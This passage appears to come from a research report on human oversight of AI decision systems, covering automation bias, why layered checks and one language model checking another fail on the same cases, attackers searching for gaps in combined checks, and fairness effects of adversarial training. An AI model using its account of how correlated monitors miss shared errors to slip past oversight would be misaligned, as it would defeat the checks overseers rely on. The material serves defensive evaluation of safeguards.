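The most important difference between these studies is probably whether the reviewers had information independent of the system. The hotline workers had the call and the original records, and the better bail judges appeared to use relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The mammogram readers had only the image, and the résumé screeners had nothing to show that the recommendations were biased.

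Reviewers also have to use their extra information well. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm probably had much the same kinds of information as the better judges, but used it less well or reacted too strongly to recent events. An organisation therefore has to check whether reviewers' extra information improves their decisions.

Experience helps reviewers catch some errors but not others. The most experienced readers ignored falsely flagged aneurysms, but the most experienced mammogram readers still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggested one was wrong. Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience didn't help to explain participants' choices. Experience in a job may help people recognise a bad diagnosis but not a biased pattern.

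Complex tasks and time pressure can also make people rely more on a system, according to earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues gave their résumé screeners about a minute per qualified candidate, to resemble real recruitment.

The direction of an error can also affect whether reviewers catch it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low but discount those that were too high. An agency that tests its reviewers with only one kind of planted error could easily overestimate how many of the other kind they would catch.

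### Training and explanations

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce, but the evidence for it is weak. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training and still did much worse when given wrong advice. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Wilson and colleagues tested a short exercise similar to those used in unconscious-bias training. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, either before or after they screened résumés. Taking the test first appeared to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit a stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13%.

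The 13% figure should be read with caution because none of the individual comparisons behind it was significant, although the order of the tasks did have a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job. The effect also concerned stereotypes about jobs and doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI, so an employer shouldn't treat the test as a substitute for fixing the system.

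Explanations are another popular remedy. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw an image-based explanation of the model's prediction. When the model was biased, their accuracy was 9.1 percentage points lower than without AI, compared with 11.3 points lower for clinicians who saw the prediction alone. The 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations of this kind might help a little, but they left most of the harm in place.

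An explanation is useful only if the reviewer can check it against something. If a model rejects an applicant because of a four-year gap in employment, the recruiter can look for the missing job on the résumé. A highlighted area on a chest X-ray shows which part of the image the model used, but not whether it interpreted that part correctly.

### Warnings about particular cases

A more promising approach is to warn reviewers about the cases most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors for three of them. The design was partly the same as the earlier trial's, but this time both groups received wrong advice and only one received help in spotting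 it.

Physicians who received help saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings averaged assessments by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the help worked, and the wide interval means the benefit could be small. The warnings also depend on the other models detecting the error. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar data, the light would be green when the physician most needed a warning.

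A hospital could also hide recommendations that are likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, the researchers identified a range of scores for which the AI's advice did more harm than good, and estimated that withholding advice in that range would have reduced misled diagnoses by 41.7%. This estimate may be too optimistic because it came from a simulation that used the same clinicians' answers to choose the range and to estimate the benefit.

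*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) examined a related strategy, in which a second model decides when to withhold the first model's predictions because they may be less accurate for some groups of patients. It concluded that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI. A clinician can't defer to a withheld prediction, but the patients whom the model serves badly also get less help from it. The clinician needs enough time and skill to decide those cases alone.

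### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Sánchez describes a framework in which clinicians form hypotheses before consulting the system and then investigate any disagreement with it. The review does not present this framework as a tested remedy.

Reviewers can still abandon a good first decision when they see the system's recommendation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their first readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI.

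A radiologist who notices an overlooked shadow has a good reason to change a reading, because they can look at the shadow again. Deferring to the AI might also be sensible if the AI is usually better, but it removes the independence that the first reading was meant to provide. A hospital could ask radiologists for the specific finding behind each change, and keep the original readings to measure later whether the changes were improvements.

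Making reviewers feel responsible for their decisions may also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and Dratsch suggests it as a safeguard in the RSNA release. But accountability can backfire if managers investigate only the errors that follow an override, because reviewers then have a reason to agree with the system.

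## How much protection do several imperfect checks give together?

The combined protection of several safeguards is usually estimated by multiplying their miss rates. A check's miss rate is the share of faults within its reach that it fails to detect. If one check misses 10% of faults and another misses 20%, this product rule predicts that 2% will get past both.

Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail on the same cases.

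### The product rule and its assumptions

Suppose software misreads a date in 500 of the applications an employer receives, creating a false gap in each person's employment. Three checks could catch the error: a program that looks for odd dates, a recruiter who reads the file, and the applicant, who gets a copy of the extracted data to confirm. The program misses 40% of the errors, the recruiter 50% and the applicant 30%. The product rule predicts that the number escaping all three will be

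500 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30

This assumes that every check can reach the same errors. If the recruiter had time to open only half the files, the recruiter's miss rate across all 500 errors would be 75%, and 45 would go undetected. The rule also assumes that staff correct every detected error. If they correct only 80% of the 470 detected errors, 94 of those remain along with the 30 undetected ones, for a total of 124.

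The assumption that most often fails is independence, meaning that a miss by the program doesn't change the recruiter's chance of a miss. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on accident prevention at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that engineers can't work out the combined strength of several barriers by counting them, because a common cause can disable more than one.

### Easy and hard faults

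Some errors are harder to notice than others, whoever is looking. An easy one might be a job that ends before it starts, while a hard one might be a plausible two-year gap. Suppose half of the 500 errors are easy and half are hard, and the checks are independent within each half.

| | 250 easy errors | 250 hard errors | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's miss rate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recruiter's miss rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
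| Applicant's miss rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share that escape all three | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.141 |
| Number that escape | 0.5 | 70 | 70.5 |

The average miss rates are the same as before, but about 71 errors go undetected instead of 30, and nearly all of them are hard. An error the program misses is probably a hard one, so the recruiter is more likely to miss it too.

Based on average miss rates alone, anywhere from zero to 150 errors could get past all three checks, depending on how often the checks miss the same errors. The total would be 150 if the program and the recruiter both missed everything the applicant missed.

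For two checks, A and B, the exact formula is

share that escape both = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the faults that are hard for A are also hard for B. For each fault, we subtract A's average miss rate from A's miss rate for that fault, do the same for B, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. For the program and the recruiter, both differences are −0.3 for easy errors and +0.3 for hard ones, so the covariance is 0.09. The share of errors that escape both is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, or 145 errors instead of the predicted 100.

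### Two models of difficulty

The theory comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by separate teams would still fail together.

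They described each input by its difficulty, θ, the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from programmers chosen at random, then

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the difference between the two rates is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. The rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the other 10% causes one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000, but the actual rate is one in 1,000.

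In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Because each method has its own difficult inputs, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair can fail together less often than independence predicts.

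*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to methods of finding faults, which is closer to what an employer or a benefits agency does. It uses data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. In the final data, 27 students read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved.

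| Share of planted faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By a code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| By a tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| By one of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| By one of each, using each fault's own miss rates | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| By two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| By two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 2, code reading and testing had different weaknesses. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the code readers and 28% of the testers. A reader and a tester together would therefore miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. In both programs, two people using the same method would miss more faults than a mixed pair, even though the readers were better than the testers on average.

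Sixteen faults are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision, and the joint figures were calculated from individual results because nobody worked in pairs. But the advice seems sound. An agency whose reviewers miss half of all errors would probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second reviewer who reads the same file in the same way.

### Programs that fail together

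In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each separately write a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

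About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't always true when the computer rounds its numbers. The students' shared background doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others, or that ordinary testing had already removed the mistakes that only one person would make.

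The experiment covered a single small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that redundancy is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and reached a similar result. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake, using the wrong circle in a geometry problem, appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

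Combining the AI-written programs still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote of three failed an average of 131. But voting couldn't correct a fault that at least two of the three programs shared, and the worst trios failed 419 tests.

### Shared errors between AI models

Many organisations now use one language model to check another, for example to audit a screener's explanations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often 15 models accept the same false claims. They write the joint error rate as

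joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[ p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the covariance formula in another form. The joint error can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates.

Gorbett and colleagues examined the models' answers and used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

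The formula shows why choosing a model from a different family helps so little. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A buyer should therefore care more about the checking model's accuracy than about who made it.

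*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Voting doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

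Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure wrongful rejection. It does show that an applicant rejected by one firm's software can't count on an independent assessment from the next firm's.

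### Why the product rarely fits the three safeguards

The checks for misread dates all target the same error in the same files. Fairness audits, robustness tests and human review mostly target different faults, and a safeguard that can't detect a fault has a miss rate of 1 for that fault.

Suppose an employer has 500 faults, of which only an audit could detect 200, only a robustness test could detect 150 and only a reviewer could detect 150. With miss rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 within their own areas, the number that escape is

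(200 × 0.4) + (150 × 0.5) + (150 × 0.3) = 200

An employer that multiplied the three miss rates would expect 30 of the 500 faults to remain. The safeguards are still worth having, since all 500 would remain without them. But each one covers a different area, so the others won't catch the faults it misses.

Even this sum doesn't account for how many decisions each safeguard can affect. An audit or robustness test examines a system, so one finding can prevent thousands of bad decisions, whereas a human reviewer's correction to a single case usually helps one person.

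For example, a fault in the screener might make it wrongly reject 200 applicants from group B. A pre-launch audit has an 80% chance of finding the fault, and if it doesn't, recruiters later reverse half of the wrongful rejections. On average, 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 people per employer would remain wrongly rejected. Four out of five employers would have none, and the fifth would have about 100.

Recruiters may also catch fewer than half of the biased rejections that the audit missed. If they can't see the bias in one file, as participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment couldn't, they probably can't see it in the other 199 either, so nearly all of those applicants would stay rejected.

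### Shared causes of failure

Safeguards that examine different things can still fail for the same reason.

| Shared cause | Fairness audit | Robustness test | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data leave out people with foreign qualifications | They aren't in the figures, so no gap appears | The tester never alters one of their résumés | Recruiters never practise on their files |
| Labels repeat past managers' prejudice | The auditor counts prejudiced rejections as correct | The tester tries to keep those rejections stable | Recruiters learned from the same past hires |
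| One vendor supplies everything | The vendor chooses the records | The vendor chooses the attacks | The vendor decides what the recruiter sees |
| The budget is too small | The sample is too small to reveal a gap | The tester runs only standard attacks | Recruiters get a minute per file |

Hiring a separate firm for each check doesn't remove all of these links. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that two organisations can have separate staff, managers and funding but use the same language model, and so share its blind spots. Models from different vendors may also have learned from much of the same public text.

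Wrong labels are especially troublesome because they can distort both the checks and the measurement of how well the checks work. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimating quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. With that correlation, 30 estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The models might have learned the same mistakes, but errors in the answer key would also make them all appear wrong on the same questions.

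The budget is probably the easiest cause of joint failure to overlook, because it doesn't appear in any technical description of the safeguards. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the conditions that could make many AI safety methods fail at once. An employer in a hurry is likely to cut the audit, the testing and the time recruiters have for review all together.

Some dependencies between checks are easy to remove. Recruiters can work from the original résumé instead of the text the software extracted, so that a misread date doesn't reach both the model and the reviewer. An auditor can give a sample of rejected applicants a work test, as described earlier, instead of relying on past managers' ratings.

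### Attackers look for the gap

A miss rate is an average over a set of cases, and an attacker doesn't pick cases at random. In the example with easy and hard errors, 14% escape overall, but an attacker who could always choose a hard one would succeed 28% of the time. If one kind of input gets past every check, an attacker who finds it can succeed every time, however low the average is.

Repeated attempts also matter. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through as

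1 − (1 − m)^N

where m is the chance that one attempt passes every defence. With miss rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, m is 0.06. One applicant who tries a trick once has a 6% chance, but if 50 applicants try different tricks, there is a 95% chance that at least one works. Others can then copy it.

Lohn's model gives fairly encouraging results for adding defences. Each independent defence reduces m by a constant factor, so a few more can offset a huge increase in attempts. In this example, a fourth check that misses 30% of attempts would reduce the 95% to about 60%.

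The checks give less protection if attackers learn from their failures. Lohn considers an attacker who, once past a defence, can always get past it again. An attacker who makes independent attempts against the three checks would fail about 16 times, on average, before succeeding, while one who learns would fail only about five times. Rejected applicants usually don't find out which check they failed, which makes learning harder, but a résumé-writing service with hundreds of clients could work out which it was. The defender can watch for repeated attempts and repair a check once someone has beaten it.

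### Measuring joint misses with planted faults

An agency can plant errors to test its reviewers, and the same errors can show how often several checks fail together. Every check has to run on every planted error, and nobody should see another check's result first, because automation bias would then affect the count of joint failures.

Suppose the employer plants 200 misread dates. The program misses 80, the recruiters miss 100, and both miss 58. The joint miss rate is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 35%. If the misses were independent, the expected rate would be 20%, well below that range. Dividing 29% by 20% gives 1.45, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a similar ratio as a measure of independence. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and a higher one means the checks tend to miss the same faults.

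The number of faults needed for a margin of error of h either way is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h²

where p is the expected joint miss rate. If p is 6%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 540 planted faults, and a margin of one point takes about 2,200. Fewer are enough to expose a badly wrong prediction. Around 110 would give the employer about an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate was 14% and not 6%.

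Very low joint miss rates are much harder to confirm. If 100 planted faults are tested and none gets past every check, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted faults, all of them caught. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

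With three checks, the organisation has to count the faults that all three miss, because results for each pair don't determine that number. Suppose each check misses half of the faults, and both checks in any pair miss the same quarter, as they would if the checks were independent. The share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 25%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same point about systems in which three AI workers vote.

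An unrealistic mix of planted errors distorts the joint miss rate even more than it distorts the miss rate of a single check. With the miss rates in the earlier table, an employer that planted only easy errors would measure a joint miss rate of 0.2%, and one that planted only hard errors would measure 28%. Past errors revealed by complaints are a good source of errors to plant, though they leave out the ones nobody noticed. Reporting results separately for each kind of error is safer than reporting only an average.

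Auditors can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An employer could ask two models whether applicant A has more experience than applicant B, and then ask the reverse. But two models that consistently give the same wrong answer would pass this test.

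Planting faults works well for testing reviewers, who can examine hundreds of cases, but it is expensive for audits and robustness tests. To measure an auditor's miss rate, the employer would have to build many versions of the screener, each with a different hidden fault, and pay for an audit of each. If the auditor missed the fault in four of 20 versions, the true miss rate could still be from about 6% to 44%.

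## When does one safeguard help or undermine another?

A joint miss rate describes safeguards that don't affect one another, but in real organisations they often do. Recruiters can undo the equality that an auditor found in a model's recommendations. Training a model to resist manipulation can shift its errors between groups, and an attacker can exploit the rules for human review to exhaust the reviewers.

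### Fair recommendations and unfair decisions

An audit of a model measures its recommendations, but applicants have to live with the final decision. Suppose the model recommends a share m of a group, and recruiters follow a share a of those recommendations and reverse a share b of the rejections. The group's final selection rate is

(m × a) + (1 − m) × b

If the model recommends 20% of the candidates in both group A and group B, its impact ratio is 1. But recruiters might follow 90% of its recommendations for A and 75% for B, and reverse 5% of its rejections for A and 2% for B. The final selection rates are then 22% and 16.6%, an impact ratio of 0.75.

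Human review can also even out a model's unequal recommendations. Suppose the model recommends 20% of group A and 15% of group B. Recruiters follow 90% of the recommendations for both groups, but reverse 5% of A's rejections and 10% of B's. They then select 22% of each group. An auditor who tested only the models would have flagged this system and passed the earlier one, even though only this one produced equal decisions.

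The European Commission's research service ran a large experiment on this problem, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The "fair" models left out both characteristics, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

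The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the same two countries. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well. Of these, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

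The professionals followed the fair model and the generic model equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic model, the professionals favoured men over women and discriminated against Italians.

The reviewers often disagreed with the models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, participants copied a moderately biased system almost exactly. Reviewers can therefore let a model's bias through even when they often disagree with the model.

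Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they saw the fair model, the generic model or no model. A model's grades seem to push everyone's choices in one direction without weakening the preferences people already have. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, which an auditor could not have learned by examining only the fair model.

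The payments were only a few euros, and real employers know more than six characteristics about an applicant. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, and individual reviewers' seemingly random disagreements clearly did not cancel out the generic model's bias.

### When people and models do better together

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 58,765 real vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a model recommended candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to a manual search. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the model's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

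Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from recruiters. This may explain part of the contrast with the Commission's experiment, which showed every applicant's gender and nationality. Hiding these details is an easy remedy when reviewers don't need them, although a CV can still reveal them indirectly.

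Another possible remedy is to tell reviewers about a model's biases when they make a decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with a model, and with a model plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. In the Commission's experiment, a general warning that the generic model could discriminate wasn't enough.

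### Discretion in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines disparities at the same Allegheny County child-welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow faulty risk scores. It compares the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of relying on the tool alone and investigating every report that scored 15 or more out of 20. The table shows the share of children whose cases led to an investigation.

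| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers disagreed with the tool in both directions. They closed the cases of 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children when the tool would have selected them for investigation. The study's totals imply that they also investigated about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children when the tool would not have selected them. Workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's at every cutoff from 10 to 20, although the cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps for the tool alone.

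In interviews, workers explained that the tool ignored the allegation and gave high scores to families with long records of using public services. Some workers deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported. Others paid no attention to race, and one supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) asked whether workers with a scoring tool did better than workers without one. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children fell by 3.3 percentage points after the tool was introduced, from 10.9 points before. Among families with the highest scores, 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%.

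Closing a case in that range usually needs a supervisor's approval, so the gap shrank most where the county limited workers' discretion. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors still closed the cases of 21% of the children covered by this limit. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among the highest-risk families lasted.

The two studies are compatible because they compare the same arrangement, workers using the tool, with different alternatives. In one, this arrangement produced less disparity than the tool would have alone, and in the other, it produced less than workers had without the tool. Neither result shows that more discretion is always fairer.

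A smaller gap could also come from worse decisions, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at what happened to the children. The share of reports that workers closed but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. This suggests that the tool led workers to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have missed. But among the highest-risk families of both races, more investigations ended without a child entering foster care, and some of those investigations may have been unnecessary.

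Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. Their main comparison is also between periods, so another change in 2016 could explain some of the difference. To check this, they compared against reports of abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Relative to those cases, the racial gap in removals from home fell by 1.7 points, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. They cite a randomised trial elsewhere that also found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities, although only 4% of the children in that system were Black.

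These results may not carry over to other places or kinds of decision. Eiermann observes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most studies of how risk scores affect officials cover a single jurisdiction. Cheng and colleagues cite bail research in which judges using an algorithm produced larger racial gaps than either the judges or the algorithm alone.

### Auditing the model with its reviewers

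To learn how a decision system treats people, an auditor has to examine recommendations, overrides and final decisions separately for each group. The EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and an audit of the model can't measure that effect. In WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), the auditor Gemma Galdón-Clavell described how the interaction between people and systems complicates audits, especially when recruiters use another company's software and can see little of how it works.

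An employer can measure the interaction by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. If recruiters select 22% of group A and 20% of group B without the recommendation, but 22% and 16% with it, the recommendations are widening the gap. The sample needs to be random because recruiters who choose when to use a model, as at Jobindex, may use it more for some kinds of vacancy than others.

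*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Commission's full report on its experiment, recommends monitoring the outcomes of assisted decisions, letting reviewers justify their overrides, showing them data on their own performance and biases, and giving them clearer guidance on when to override. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so reviewers told to "use your judgement" may reproduce the employer's habits.

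### Deferral can widen the gap in errors

An unbiased reviewer can still help one group more than another, because the rules for deferring cases to a person determine which of the model's errors that person sees. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to assess 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and reviewers check the 200 claims in each group for which the model's confidence is lowest. The model makes 100 errors for group A, most of them with low confidence, so reviewers see 80 of them. It makes 150 errors for group B, but many of them with high confidence, so reviewers see only 60.

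The reviewers treat both groups alike. They correct 60% of the wrong recommendations they see and wrongly reverse 5% of the right ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Errors in automatic decisions | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Errors left or added by reviewers | 38 | 31 | −7 |
| Total errors with review | 58 | 121 | 63 |

Review reduces errors for both groups, so abolishing it would be a poor way to make the system fairer. But group B has 1.5 times as many errors as group A before review and about twice as many afterwards. An auditor who looked only at reviewers' decisions would see slightly fewer errors for group B and might conclude that the system favoured it.

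A model may instead be unsure about group B more often, perhaps because it learned from fewer examples. Human reviewers would then see more of the model's errors about group B, but people in that group would wait longer for a decision. The agency should therefore report deferral rates, waiting times and errors by group. If confidence scores are less reliable for one group, the agency can recalibrate the scores or add deferral rules that don't depend on them.

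### Resistance to attack and gaps between groups

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss, so it can leave a small group vulnerable to attack while the average improves. If 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, an attack that flips 15% of A's decisions and 65% of B's has an overall success rate of 20%.

Research on this problem began with images. *GF-Score* (2026) traces it to studies from 2021, which found that adversarial training makes models much more robust for some classes (kinds of object) than for others. According to *FERD* (2025), raising average robustness doesn't solve the problem. Since the 2021 studies, researchers have tried giving vulnerable classes more weight, adjusting the strength of the training attacks for each class, and training directly for the worst-protected class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft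 Label Distillation* (2025) describes several of these methods. *GF-Score* adds a way to measure differences in robustness between classes in a deployed model, without retraining or attacking it.

Equal protection for different classes doesn't guarantee equal protection for different groups of people. In a credit model, the classes are borrowers who repay and borrowers who default, and each contains members of every group.

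In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) directly tested the effect on men and women. They trained models to predict, without using sex as an input, which of 45,222 people in an old census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. An attacker could change six numerical fields, including age and working hours. The table gives results for their simpler model, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, so guessing scores 50%. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

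| Training and test | Balanced accuracy | Gap in predictions of high income | Gap in high earners correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered data | 76.5% | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary, under attack | 64.1% | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial, unaltered data | 74.0% | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Adversarial, under attack | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial with parity limit, unaltered data | 69.1% | 9.1 | −3.0 |
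| Adversarial with parity limit, under attack | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |

The attack widened the gap in predictions by 4.9 points for the ordinary model but only 0.7 points for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore protected fairness against the attack but left the original gap almost unchanged. On unaltered data, it appeared to widen the gap in the share of high earners correctly identified, from 12.2 to 17.3 points. That increase is uncertain because this measure varied by four or five points between runs. The increase was under one point in the small neural network that Rivas and Frank also tested.

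To reduce the original gap, they added a parity limit, τ, during training:

(men's average predicted probability − women's average predicted probability)² ≤ τ

The table uses τ = 0.015, which allows a difference of about 12 percentage points in the average probability. This roughly halved the gap in predictions, but it reversed the gap in correctly identified high earners. The share of high-earning men whom the model identified fell by 15.8 points, and the share of high-earning women rose by 4.5. The new gap was therefore

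17.3 − 15.8 − 4.5 = −3.0

Most of the improvement in parity came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. With the strictest limit, the gap in predictions under attack was only 0.25 points, but balanced accuracy fell to 59.0% and the model identified high-earning women 19.9 points more often than high-earning men. Judged only by the gap in predictions, this model would have seemed the fairest.

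The attack was designed to cause errors, not disparities, so one designed to widen the gap might widen it more. Rivas and Frank also did not test a parity limit without adversarial training, so their results don't show what the combination adds. The lesson for a lender is to repeat the fairness audit after any robustness training, on both ordinary and attacked records, using more than one measure.

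### False alarms and poisoned records

Software that detects manipulation can treat groups unequally even if their members are equally honest. For example, people who write in another language or alphabet may more often use résumé templates that trigger false alarms. Suppose a detector in the hypothetical screener wrongly flags 1% of group A's 6,000 applicants (60 people) and 4% of group B's 4,000 (160 people).

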